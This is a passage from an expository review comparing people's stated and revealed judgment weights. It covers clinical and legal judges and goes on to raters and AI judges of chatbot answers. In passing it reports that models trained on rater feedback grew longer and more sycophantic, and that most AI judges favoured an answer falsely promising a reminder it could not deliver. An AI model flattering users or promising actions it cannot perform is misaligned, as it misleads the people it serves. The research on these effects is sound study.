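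If the cues are more closely correlated, the division of weight between them becomes very uncertain. Suppose accuracy and length correlate 0.9 with each other, and the rater's scores correlate 0.55 with accuracy and 0.60 with length. The relative weights are then 8 per cent for accuracy and 92 per cent for length. If the two correlations with her scores were swapped, the weights would be swapped too. In a sample of 100 answers, a gap of at least 0.05 between those correlations would occur about one time in six if they were really equal. A researcher might therefore report that length had 92 per cent of the weight and yet have little evidence against the rater's claim that she went by accuracy.

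A cue can receive a large coefficient even when it does not correlate with the judgments. In an example Hoffman used, one cue correlates 0.4 with the judgments and another does not correlate with them, but the two cues correlate about 0.7 with each other. Their coefficients are 0.80 and −0.57. The second cue would have this coefficient even if the judge had never seen it. Its relative weight is zero, which is one reason Hoffman preferred relative weights. Relative weights do not solve the problem of two closely related cues that both correlate with the judgments.

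Researchers can avoid the problem by writing cases in which the cues are uncorrelated. But some of the combinations may be rare in real life, and people may not judge strange cases in their usual way. Followers of Brunswik therefore want the cases to resemble the ones people normally meet, with the same correlations between cues. Dhami used uncorrelated cues in her study of magistrates and had two magistrates check that the cases were plausible.

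### Early doubts about self-insight

Self-insight is the match between a person's stated and revealed weights. Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) made the first major assessment of it in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*, where they reviewed the early research and concluded that there were serious discrepancies between the two. In one study from that period, people judged the future growth of poor countries from four cues and reported using many more cues than had a detectable effect on their judgments.

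By 1978, John and Edwards thought this conclusion was no longer justified, if it ever had been. They cited several studies in which stated and fitted weights agreed fairly well. In one, 14 people rated imaginary instructors on ten qualities, and the rankings of their stated and fitted weights had an average correlation of 0.55, with individual correlations from −0.13 to 0.84. In another, by Cook and Stewart, agreement seemed to depend on the number of cues. People's stated weights explained 88 to 95 per cent as much variation as the fitted weights when they judged applicants for financial aid on three cues, but 68 to 79 per cent as much when they judged applicants for graduate school on seven.

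Experience may make self-insight worse. In 1972, Slovic and two colleagues compared stockbrokers with business students. The average stated and fitted weights correlated 0.79 among the students but 0.34 among the brokers. Slovic suggested that the students had recently learned to evaluate a stock step by step, while the brokers did it more or less automatically. These correlations, like those in Nisbett and Bellows's study, are rough figures based on group averages, here across eight cues.

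John and Edwards also objected to using correlations to compare weights. Suppose one person gives two cues weights of 0.9999 and 0.0001, and another gives them 0.5001 and 0.4999. The first person almost ignores the second cue, while the other counts both almost equally, yet their weights correlate perfectly. John and Edwards preferred to compare the judgments that each set of weights would produce. This method can overstate how well people know their own weights, because when cues rise and fall together, very different weights can put the cases in nearly the same order.

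### Recognising one's own weights

People may know more about their weights than they can put into numbers. *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) describes a 1989 study in which Reilly and Doherty tested this with 40 graduating accounting students. Each student evaluated 160 imaginary job offers that varied on 19 attributes, and the researchers calculated each student's weights. Later, 11 of the students returned and looked at a table of all 40 students' weights, with one row per student. Seven picked out their own row. If all 11 had guessed, each would have had a 1 in 40 chance of being right, and the probability of seven correct guesses would have been about two in a billion.

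Doherty and his co-authors compare this to knowing one's own face, which most people could not describe well in words and numbers but can easily find among photographs. Reilly and Doherty (1992) repeated and extended the finding in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*.

The result is good evidence that the fitted weights reflect something real about the students, since they could not have recognised a meaningless equation. It is less clear how much the students knew about their own weights. A student who cared unusually strongly about one attribute, such as location, could have found the right row from that number alone and been wrong about the other 18. The test also had no observer control, and a close friend might have picked out the same row. Recognition is also of limited use to an overseer, because someone has to calculate the weights first.

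Doherty found much weaker results when people had to produce the numbers themselves. In a study of salaries at Bowling Green State University, faculty members assigned ranks and salaries to profiles of their colleagues, and 40 of them also said how much each factor had counted. The researchers then predicted salaries in cases they had set aside, using both these stated weights and weights fitted to each person's judgments. The fitted weights predicted better for all 40 people.

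### Doctors and magistrates

Kirwan and his co-authors reviewed studies of doctors who judged "paper patients", short written cases with a fixed set of clinical findings. These seem to be a fair substitute for real patients. In one comparison, a rheumatologist's judgments of real patients correlated 0.9 with judgments of the same findings on paper some weeks later. When researchers applied weights fitted to rheumatologists' judgments to a new set of patients, the weights explained 88 per cent of the variation in the doctors' judgments. The doctors' own descriptions of how they judged explained 34 per cent, even though the doctors gave these descriptions after making all their judgments. Such stated weights sometimes did no better than weighting every finding equally.

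When two rheumatologists judged severity in 50 paper patients, one gave a great deal of weight to the patient's own overall assessment and the other ignored it. The two worked in the same department, shared the care of the same patients, and believed that they judged severity in much the same way.

Small errors in self-description can hide a large disagreement. Kirwan and colleagues describe two general practitioners who diagnosed middle-ear infections from the appearance of the eardrum. Each doctor's stated rule fitted almost as well as the best-fitting rule the researchers could find, at 87 per cent against 91 for one doctor and 84 against 88 for the other. The stated rules implied that the two would agree on 80 per cent of cases, but the best-fitting rules implied only 58 per cent. An organisation that checked only whether its evaluators described the same standards could easily miss a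 difference like this.

Discussing cases may not show raters how their weights differ. Two clinicians who wanted to select patients for a trial in the same way judged 90 patients described on paper, and their judgments correlated 0.63. They then discussed their decisions in detail for an hour, and the correlation was then 0.64. It rose to 0.76 after researchers showed them charts of the weights estimated from their judgments and they talked for another hour. The charts gave them information that their own explanations had not, but this was a single pair, and the extra practice may have contributed to the rise.

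Dhami studied 81 magistrates, who decided whether imaginary defendants should get bail, bail with conditions or custody. The cases varied on nine cues, including the defendant's age, gender and race, the seriousness of the offence and the strength of the prosecution's case. After deciding, the magistrates ranked the cues by importance. Dhami compared two models that add up all the cues with a simpler one that checks cues in order and can stop at the first. The simpler model predicted the decisions best, usually from a single cue. For some magistrates, that was a cue they should consider under bail law, while for others it was a feature of the defendant or a cue related to crime control. The magistrates did not report being influenced by the cues that fell outside the law.

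The magistrates were also confident, rating their certainty at 8.3 out of 10 on average, and the more confident ones were no more consistent when they saw the same case twice. But Dhami estimated each magistrate's rule from only 27 cases, which is few for nine cues, so any one magistrate's main cue is uncertain. An overseer who relies on the magistrates' ranking of the cues gets the wrong answer whether they were unaware of the cues outside the law or just unwilling to rank them highly, and it is hard to tell which was the case.

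Burglars did better in a similar test. *Simply criminal* reports a study in which burglars judged whether houses were occupied. Most correctly named the cue that mattered most in the models fitted to their judgments, which was whether a vehicle was present. Their accounts matched the models more closely when the researchers asked an open question after each decision than when they asked for importance ratings at the end. Burglars have no official list of factors to consider, which may have made it easier to name the cue they relied on most.

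### Choosing homes and films

The strongest evidence that people can know their weights comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They recruited 300 Americans for each of three studies. Each participant made 100 choices between two options, using a table that listed nine attributes of each. These attributes are cues in lens-model terms because the table displays them directly. Two studies used imaginary rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, rated on qualities such as plot, dialogue and cinematography, and participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing but didn't warn them that they would have to report it.

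Much of the earlier research fitted the same kind of weighted sum to everyone. Morris and his co-authors also allowed for three shortcuts. People might choose on a single attribute, give equal weight to every attribute they care about, or consider only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. The researchers found the combination of shortcuts and the weights that best fitted each person's choices. Only 40 per cent of the participants used the full weighted sum. After making their choices, participants read a plain description of each shortcut, said how well it described what they had done, and rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

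The researchers then calculated the correlation between each person's nine reported weights and their nine fitted weights. The table gives the averages. The first study of homes showed everyone the same pairs, and the second generated new pairs for each person.

| | Homes, same pairs | Homes, new pairs | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported and fitted weights, everyone | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
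| Only each person's three heaviest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Observers' guesses and fitted weights | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |
| People who described their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the participants in the studies of homes chose on a single attribute, compared with 15 per cent in the study of films. Someone who always takes the bigger home can get a perfect correlation just by saying so. The correlations for homes remain high without these people, so they don't explain the high averages. People can also easily name the attributes they ignored, but this doesn't explain the averages either, because the correlations for homes remain high when only the three most important attributes count. For films, the correlation for the top three attributes is 0.42, so people had only a moderate idea of how their main criteria compared. People were also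 less accurate about their method than about their weights. Guessing would have given the right combination of shortcuts about 17 per cent of the time. Participants were right two to three times as often, but most still got at least one shortcut wrong.

The study included the observer control that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. The researchers paired new participants with the original ones, showed them all of their partner's choices and asked them to report the partner's weights and method. Only the observers earned a bonus for accuracy, but they still did worse than the original participants. For homes, the original participants' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' reports did, and for films they explained five times as much.

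The choosers therefore knew something that neither their choices nor common knowledge revealed, but they need not have been directly aware of their thinking. They might have remembered earlier decisions about homes, or known that they personally hate small rooms. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about themselves, and observers who were demographically similar to their partners were no better at guessing. Alternatively, many participants may have put a rule into words early on, such as "take the bigger one unless the kitchen is awful", and later remembered it. They would then know their rule, but the result would be little evidence about influences that people never put into words.

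The observers also had a hard task, since they had to infer nine weights by looking through 100 choices. An overseer with the same choices could instead run the regression, which defines the right answer in this study. Self-reports would be more useful when an evaluator has made only a few judgments or when nobody has measured the cues.

Before they knew the results, 147 decision scientists and others with or working towards doctorates predicted how accurate people would be in the studies of homes. On average, they predicted a correlation of 0.44 between reported and fitted weights, which was too low. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior faculty members gave the lowest predictions, averaging 0.32. The experts were almost exactly right about the method, however, predicting that 36 per cent of people would describe it correctly.

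Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Part of this spread is noise, because a correlation across nine attributes is a rough measure. Tests of attention and reasoning did not predict who would be accurate. Questionnaires about people's insight into themselves didn't either, so an overseer could not have found the accurate participants by asking who felt they understood their own choices.

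### When the regression or the question is at fault

Stated and fitted weights can differ even when people have good self-insight. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that researchers try to recover the same rule twice, once from people's judgments and once by asking them, and that either attempt can fail. For example, the questions may lack what Newell and Shanks call relevance or sensitivity.

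The regression can misrepresent a rater's rule because a weight depends on the cases as well as on the person. Suppose a rater rejects any answer with a dangerous error and otherwise prefers longer ones. If only three of 200 answers contain such an error, accuracy will explain very little of the variation in her scores, and the regression will assign nearly all the weight to length, even though she could truthfully say that accuracy comes first. If half the answers contained dangerous errors, the same rule would produce a large weight for accuracy.

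Fitting the wrong kind of equation causes similar trouble, and it may have made people in some early studies look less self-aware than they were. There is a hint of this in a 1971 study of job preferences that John and Edwards review. Among people with little job experience, stated weights predicted overall evaluations better than fitted weights did, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.41. The regression had evidently failed to recover weights that these people could report. Among experienced people, the fitted weights predicted better, with a correlation of 0.80 compared with 0.62 for the stated weights.

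The questions used to elicit weights can also be at fault. "How important is accuracy to you?" could refer to a rater's values, to what she would do if two answers differed greatly in accuracy, or to how much accuracy affected her judgments of these 200 answers. Only the last corresponds to a fitted weight. Dividing 100 points also assumes that the rule is a weighted sum, so a person with a different kind of rule has no correct answer. Hoffman accepted that his method lost some information in such cases, though he found that people were generally satisfied with it. Morris and his co-authors reduced the problem by letting people report their weights in three formats to suit different decision shortcuts.

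Faults of this kind usually make self-insight look worse than it is. Morris and colleagues argue that their figures are minimum estimates, since any error in their models adds noise that weakens the match. Their argument is reasonable for the choices they studied, but it doesn't mean that people are at least as accurate about other kinds of judgment.

### What labelled choices make easier

A table of nine labelled attributes makes introspection easier because it separates and names the cues and shows how the options compare on each. The participants could choose by applying a rule to the labels, and the questions afterwards used the same labels. A person comparing two chatbot answers has no table with rows for "length" or "confident tone". Morris and his co-authors acknowledge that people may be less aware of an influence when the attribute is less explicit. They add that repeated, low-stakes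 choices may have encouraged simple strategies that are easy to report, and that people choosing between other people might not want to notice or admit their biases.

The doctors' paper patients also came with labelled findings, so labels alone don't guarantee accurate reports. It is hard to judge how much the doctors and the home-seekers differed, because their figures aren't directly comparable. The doctors' 34 per cent, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.58, measures how well their stated rules predicted their judgments. The 0.80 for homes is a correlation between two lists of weights. The doctors may also have relied more on habit, as Slovic suspected of his stockbrokers.

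In all of these studies, the researchers asked people only about the cues on their list. If the order of the options had affected which homes people chose, nobody could have reported it on the scales, and the fitted models would have treated its effect as noise. Morris and his co-authors randomised the order of the homes and of the attributes, which kept position from distorting the weights but meant they could not test whether people were able to report its influence. They suggest that future studies add subtle visual cues that can alter such choices and test whether people can report how their choices changed.

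## What raters of AI answers say they value and what their ratings reward

People who rate chatbot answers are not given a labelled table of attributes, so they must judge for themselves whether each answer is accurate or helpful. Most of the evidence about these raters is observational. Researchers search existing ratings for features that the preferred answers share, so they can rarely be sure that a feature caused the preference.

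### How PRISM links priorities to ratings

Chen and colleagues used the PRISM data to compare people's stated priorities with their ratings. In late 2023, crowdworkers in 35 countries used sliders from 0 to 100 to say how important various qualities were in an AI model, before seeing any answers. The analysis covers seven of these qualities: factuality, helpfulness, safety, fluency, creativity, a range of viewpoints, and fit with the person's own values. Helpfulness had the highest average, 90, and fit with the person's own values had the lowest, 54.

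Each person then had about six conversations. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the person rated every answer from 1 to 100. After the conversation, the person rated the favourite answer on the seven qualities and said how much each had mattered in choosing it.

Chen and her co-authors fitted one equation to all 29,347 ratings:

rating = c + m + p + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature of the answer and each b is its weight. The term c is the same for every answer in a conversation, so it absorbs the effect of a generous rater or an easy question, and the weights come from comparing answers to the same message. The terms m and p account for the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen. The weights describe the average rater, because six conversations are too few to estimate one person's weights reliably.

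A program measured twelve features of each answer. Seven were proxies for the qualities in the survey. For example, words such as "risk" and "caution" were a proxy for safety. The survey had not asked about the other five, which included length, lists and refusals.

### Length and other features that people rewarded

The table shows how many points ratings rose or fell when a feature increased by one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference between answers to the same message.

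| Feature | Quality it stood for in the survey | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the message | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Fluency | +1.58 |
| Caution phrases | Safety | +0.05 |

*PRISM-X*, a follow-up study by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), found that length had the largest weight even though PRISM's organisers had told the models to stay under 50 words, partly to limit its influence. The effect is modest, however. In half of the conversations, the best and worst answers were at least 52 points apart. The model and the screen position accounted for 19.5 per cent of the variation within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised this only to 25.6 per cent.

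Nobody checked the facts in PRISM's answers, so the weight on length may include a preference for better content. A study that did score accuracy reached a different ranking. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analysed 128,317 votes from 2024 and 2025 on Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A language model scored every answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. Voters valued accuracy most, although length and formatting also mattered and people differed widely in how much they cared about accuracy. The two studies covered different people and models, so the addition of accuracy scores may explain only part of the difference in ranking. The model that scored accuracy may also itself favour long or confident answers. Arena doesn't ask voters what they value, so its data can't show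 whether they would have said accuracy mattered most.

What people reward also depends on the setting. In PRISM, the weight on length was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in those on a subject the person chose. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared several sets of preferences and found that PRISM's raters disliked jokes and informality, while users of the discussion site Reddit liked them. Arena's users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. A developer who switches from one group of raters to another may therefore train a model on a different rule, even if both groups say they want helpful answers.

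Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much training amplifies a slight preference for length. They used WebGPT, a dataset in which people compared answers to questions that need a paragraph or more. People chose the longer answer only 55.7 per cent of the time. Yet the scores of a reward model trained on those choices had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When the researchers trained a language model to earn high scores, its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words). When they compared answers of similar length, only 2 per cent of the gain in score remained. For technical questions, where the preferences came from website users' votes, 53 per cent of the gain remained, but those answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

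### Three measures of the same quality

A person who values factuality above the other qualities in the survey should reward factual answers with more points than other people do. To test this, researchers have to decide what counts as a factual answer. Chen and colleagues tried three measures of each quality and got three different results.

| Measure | How it scores factuality | Average match with stated priorities |
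|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 |
| Lens composite | All twelve features, weighted by how well they predict whether people perceive an answer as factual | 0.33 |
| Model profile | How factual other participants found the model that wrote the answer | 0.85 |

The match is how many points the weight on a quality rose when a person placed that quality one standard deviation higher among her own priorities. If the match were zero, a researcher could learn nothing about her ratings from her priorities. Chen and her co-authors built the composites, which are named after the lens model, and the profiles from a random half of the participants. They tested them on the other half so that no one's own perceptions could create a match.

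People who gave factuality a high priority did not reward answers full of numbers and names, but they tended to favour models that other people found factual. Text proxies alone might have made the sliders seem meaningless, because the proxies were crude. Caution phrases, for instance, had almost no association with how safe people thought an answer was, so a person who cared about safety had little reason to reward them.

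Good models tend to seem good at everything, and the seven profiles had an average correlation of 0.92 with one another. The match could have come from a general preference for better models. To check this, the researchers paired each priority with the profile for a different quality, such as a priority for safety with the profile for creativity. The average match was −0.06, down from 0.93 when they tested the profiles alone. People's priorities therefore contained some information about particular qualities.

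Why the profiles did better than the proxies is less clear. They were closer to what people perceive, but they also averaged many people's opinions, which makes them more reliable than a measure of a single answer. The composites fell in between, and the data could not clearly separate them from either. A profile also describes a model as a whole, so it can't explain why someone preferred one answer from that model to another. Even 0.85 points is small next to the 5.56 for length.

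### Requests about length and reasons for choices

The comments people wrote after each conversation were some guide to the weight they gave to length. A program picked out requests for shorter or longer answers, and found at least one request for shorter answers from 7 per cent of people and at least one for longer answers from 24 per cent. People whose comments leaned towards shorter answers gave length less weight in their other conversations. A difference of one standard deviation towards shorter answers corresponded to a drop of 0.78 points in the weight, or 0.68 when the researchers counted only comments from earlier conversations. A person's ranking of the seven survey qualities had no detectable relationship with the weight they gave to length.

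A human coder's check suggested that the program missed about four in five requests about length, and that roughly a quarter of what it flagged was not a request about length. Comments also did not predict the weight on length in the conversation they were about. One set of up to four answers may be too few to show a connection, but the result makes it harder to read the comments as descriptions of how people had just rated.

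People's reasons for choosing an answer were linked much more strongly to their perceptions of it than to its measured text features. The standardised association between citing a quality and perceiving it in the chosen answer was 0.55, compared with 0.03 for the text feature meant to match that quality and 0.05 for length. People who found an answer creative tended to cite creativity rather than every quality, which a general halo around the favourite answer would not produce. But there was no observer control, so we can't rule out that someone else who read the chosen answer would have guessed the same reasons.

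### Describing a rule at another level

The rater in the opening case, who picks long answers and calls them more accurate, may be mistaken about herself in one of two ways, each needing a different remedy. She may not care much about accuracy, in which case her stated rule is wrong. Or she may describe her perceptions correctly without knowing which cues produce them.

A researcher who measures only cues cannot tell the two cases apart, but one who also measures the rater's perceptions can. If the rater does not care about accuracy, her ratings will not follow her own impressions of accuracy either. In the PRISM data, measures based on perception matched stated priorities better, and reasons followed perceptions closely. Both findings favour the second explanation. Chen and her co-authors regard it as a theory that still needs a direct test. Such a test would vary the length and accuracy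 of answers independently, and ask people beforehand about both in equally concrete terms.

Raters can correctly describe which perceived qualities they reward and still give misleading ratings, because their perceptions can be wrong. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to write in different tones. They asked crowdworkers to mark answers that contained factual errors and instructed them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table excludes refusals.

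| Tone the researchers asked for | Answers that crowdworkers marked as containing a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No particular tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The confident answers contained errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, but crowdworkers marked errors in them less than a third as often. In the same study, one group's overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with another group's ratings of assertiveness. The study is closer to an experiment than the PRISM analysis because the researchers set the tone of the answers. But the instruction also tended to make cautious answers shorter, with fewer claims that could be false. The researchers also knew what they were looking for when they checked the facts. Even so, a few disputed errors could not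 explain the gap between 2.2 and 24.6 per cent.

A crowdworker in that study could sincerely say that she had marked down every answer she believed to be false. A developer would be wrong to conclude from this that the ratings rewarded truth, and training on them could make a model more confident without making it more accurate. She would need a way to check the facts, or the developer would need to measure tone separately and correct for it, since asking her to reflect harder on her values wouldn't help.

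A more concrete question may be enough for cues that people can see and name. Someone who can't say how length affects her idea of "informative" can still say that she wants shorter answers, and PRISM's comments suggest that such requests carry information. Tone is harder to ask about, because few people would say they want an answer that sounds surer than it should.

### Predicting a person's next choice

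Stated preferences could still be useful if they helped to predict what someone will choose. Chen and colleagues tested this by holding back conversations and predicting which of two answers a person had rated higher. An equation with the same weights for everyone was right for 65.8 per cent of pairs. Adding information about the individual hardly changed this:

| Information added | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
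|---|---|
| The person's comments about length and format | +0.13 |
| The person's past ratings of each model | +0.13 |
| Slider priorities, combined with model profiles | +0.02 |
| Reasons given for other choices | −0.17 |
| Slider priorities, combined with text features | −0.23 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |

A more flexible statistical method with no personal information added 1.11 points. Of the types of personal information added, only the comments had a confidence interval entirely above zero, and the researchers made twelve such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons.

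People differed enough in how much they rewarded length that, if the differences followed a bell curve, about one person in eleven would prefer shorter answers. But estimates for the same person from two random halves of her conversations were almost unrelated. In simulations, even raters with stable preferences produced this result when each had only six conversations. The small gain of 0.13 points therefore shows how little can be learned about a person from six conversations, and is not evidence that raters are all alike.

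Collecting more choices from each person may help. In simulations based on the Arena votes, Fradkin and colleagues picked the best of ten models' answers for each user. The chosen answer beat the best single model's answer 54 per cent of the time when they used only the question, and 65 per cent of the time when they had full knowledge of the user's tastes. Forty simulated comparisons were enough to close more than half of the gap in user satisfaction. These figures are predictions from a statistical model of the voters, and no real user judged the results. Movva and colleagues also improved their predictions of preferences in another dataset by learning separate weights for each rater.

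*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) collected many more choices from each person. Sixty readers first filled in a survey about their reading habits and tastes, including how much they valued qualities such as original style and gripping plots. Each then read 100 pairs of literary extracts, about 150 words each, and chose one from each pair. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the remaining ten with 75.8 per cent accuracy. The best method that used the survey reached 62 to 63 per cent, and the researchers concluded that stated preferences were of limited use.

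The comparison is weaker evidence against the survey than it looks. The researchers tested the winning model after each of ten rounds of training and kept its best score on the ten held-back pairs. Ten independent rounds of guessing would produce a best score of about 74 per cent on average. Successive rounds of training are not independent guesses, so choosing the best round inflated the score by less than this suggests, but the inflation could still be large. A simpler model trained on a reader's own choices, without this selection, scored 62 per cent, about the same as the best survey-based method. The survey-based method also learned from other readers' choices, and the study did not test it without the survey answers, so it is hard to tell how much the answers added beyond the tastes that most readers share.

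The survey and the choices also concerned different things. Readers may love a gripping plot, but a 150-word extract has little room for one. Survey answers and choices showed signs of agreement where the survey was closer to the extracts. For example, one group of nine readers made similar choices that favoured suspense, and all nine had said they enjoyed crime, mystery or thriller stories.

PRISM-X tested personal preferences on real people instead of held-back data. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and showed them their 2023 descriptions of how an AI should behave. Ninety-two per cent agreed that these still reflected their preferences, although it is easy to agree with one's own words. Each person then talked to four versions of a language model without knowing which was which. One was the generic model, one was further trained on everyone's PRISM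 ratings, and one had training that also took account of the person's own ratings. The fourth received a written description of the person, which for some people covered only demographics and for others included stated preferences and past conversations.

When people saw one answer from each version, they chose the individually trained model 31.8 per cent of the time, the model trained on everyone's ratings 28.5 per cent, the generic model 22.0 per cent and the model with the written description 17.7 per cent. Most of the gain over the generic model therefore came from the pooled ratings, which fits the small gains from personalisation that Chen and her co-authors found.

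The poor result for written descriptions is weak evidence that stated preferences are useless, because the models given descriptions also wrote the shortest opening answers. Those answers averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 355 for the trained models. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. After the researchers adjusted for length, the models with descriptions were no longer at a clear disadvantage in people's choices and rankings.

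People are not fully consistent, which also limits how well any method could do. When participants rated and ranked the same four conversations, their ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite only 68.8 per cent of the time. Agreement was far lower, at 30 to 39 per cent, between what people said they preferred and what they did, such as which model they wrote to first or how much they wrote. A person's revealed rule can therefore depend on which behaviour a researcher uses to infer it.

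The trained models also show what PRISM's ratings rewarded, since they differed from the generic model mainly because of those ratings. They gave longer and more specific answers, behaved more like a friend, and were more sycophantic, meaning that they flattered people or agreed with them too readily. With length held constant, each extra point for sycophancy on a ten-point scale was associated with a preference rating 2.25 points higher out of 100. Another language model scored these traits, so the exact figures depend on its judgment. In PRISM's survey, people had rated fit with their own values, the quality closest to agreeing with the user, as the least important of seven qualities.

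## Estimating a model judge's priorities from its verdicts

If the budget allows, a researcher can ask an AI judge about dozens of attributes in tens of thousands of answer pairs and fit a separate set of weights for each judge. PRISM's participants, by contrast, rated their perceptions of only one answer per conversation. If the judge works from a rubric, researchers can also compare that stated rule with the weights fitted to the judge's verdicts, or check whether the rubric supports those verdicts at all.

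### Separating perceptions from priorities

Two judges may prefer different answers because they perceive the answers differently, or because they perceive the same things and weight them differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes using 21 AI judges and 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. Each judge picked the better answer overall in each pair. In separate requests, it picked which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, verbosity, empathy and factual accuracy, without being asked whether that made the answer better. The judges made each attribute comparison twice, once with the answers in each order, which took 182.7 million requests. A comparison counted only if the judge picked the same answer both times.

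The researchers then did a form of policy capturing, with a choice between two answers in place of a score. For each judge, they fitted the equation

probability of choosing A = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇).

Each d is +1 if the judge found more of an attribute in answer A, −1 if it found more in answer B, and 0 if it gave no consistent reply. Each w is that attribute's weight, and b accounts for any general preference for A. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns the total into the probability that the judge chooses A, so a total of zero means an even chance. The equation predicted about 82 per cent of the judges' verdicts.

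### How far judges agree about attributes

Two judges agreed on 91.9 per cent of the attribute comparisons that counted when they chose the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9 per cent when they chose different winners. These figures exclude two small models that mostly chose whichever answer was presented second.

In one pair, a user asked for a reminder in 30 minutes to pick up milk. Answer A said that it had no concept of response time and offered to explain how to set an alarm. Answer B promised to send the reminder. All 21 judges found B more direct, and all 17 that gave a consistent reply found A more open about its limitations. Yet 10 judges preferred A and 11 preferred B. Seven human raters also all agreed about both attributes but split three to four on the winner.

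The 85.9 per cent agreement on attributes depends heavily on which comparisons the researchers counted. When judges chose different winners, both gave consistent replies to only 22 per cent of the attribute questions. Agreement between these judges fell to 69.5 per cent when the researchers used a single reply to each question. Across all the pairs used in a further check, single replies agreed 76.5 per cent of the time, almost the same as the 76.7 per cent for overall verdicts. The researchers asked for each overall verdict in only one order, so they could discard inconsistent attribute judgments but not inconsistent verdicts. The judges therefore agree about differences they can detect reliably, but the study doesn't show that they generally agree more about attributes than about winners.

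They also agree least about some of the attributes that matter most. The table includes all 21 judges.

| Attribute | Agreement when judges chose the same winner | Agreement when they chose different winners |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Harmfulness | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| Strategy quality | 91.0% | 68.4% |
| Correctness of the final answer | 91.9% | 66.0% |
| Factual accuracy | 86.9% | 64.2% |

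Judges may choose different winners because they disagree about which answer is more correct. The influence could also run the other way, through a halo effect in which a model favours an answer for some unmeasured reason and then rates it as more correct. Asking about attributes in separate requests stops a judge from justifying a verdict it has already written, but the same model still produces both the verdicts and the attribute judgments, so the attribute judgments are not an independent measurement of the answers.

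Agreement does not make those judgments accurate either. In the reminder case, 20 of the 21 judges found the promise better grounded than the admission, although nothing in the exchange suggests that the chatbot could keep it. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave three language models and a specialised classifier identical descriptions of each criterion. On ratings of chatbot replies, the judges' average agreement was 0.66 with one another and 0.31 with human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The judges also agreed more with one another than with people on the other six sets of graded criteria. Human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, which would explain part of the gap.

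### Different weights on the same attributes

Cao and colleagues found that each judge's weights were stable. When they fitted the equation separately to two halves of a judge's verdicts, the correlation between the two sets of weights ranged from 0.911 to 0.986 across judges, after a standard correction for using only half the data. The average correlation between the weights of different judges was only 0.609. In simulations where every judge had the same true weights, sampling noise lowered that average only to 0.944, so most of the difference between judges is real.

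The weights might still have differed because the judges perceived the answers differently. To test this, the researchers replaced every judge's attribute judgments with the majority view and refitted the weights. The average correlation between judges was then 0.575, so differences in perception did not explain the differences in weights. The table gives the three largest positive refitted weights for four judges.

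| Judge | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Following instructions, 0.52 | Strategy quality, 0.41 | Correctness, 0.33 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Satisfying constraints, 0.31 | Strategy quality, 0.29 | Empathy, 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | Correctness, 0.29 | Strategy quality, 0.26 | Empathy, 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Strategy quality, 0.28 | Calibration, 0.26 | Robustness, 0.23 |

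Suppose most judges think answer A follows the instructions better but answer B is more correct, and they see no other difference. Leaving b aside, the total for Gemma-4-31B is 0.52 − 0.33 = 0.19, which gives A a 55 per cent chance of being preferred. Real pairs usually differ on many attributes, so small weights can add up to a confident prediction.

Judges also disagreed when they seemed to perceive the same things. When two judges had both given consistent replies about at least 20 attributes and agreed on all of them, they chose different winners 14.5 per cent of the time. With a minimum of 40 attributes, the figure fell to 7.5 per cent. Some of the disagreement at the 20-attribute threshold may therefore come from attributes that one of the judges had not assessed consistently, although the stricter requirement also selected different pairs.

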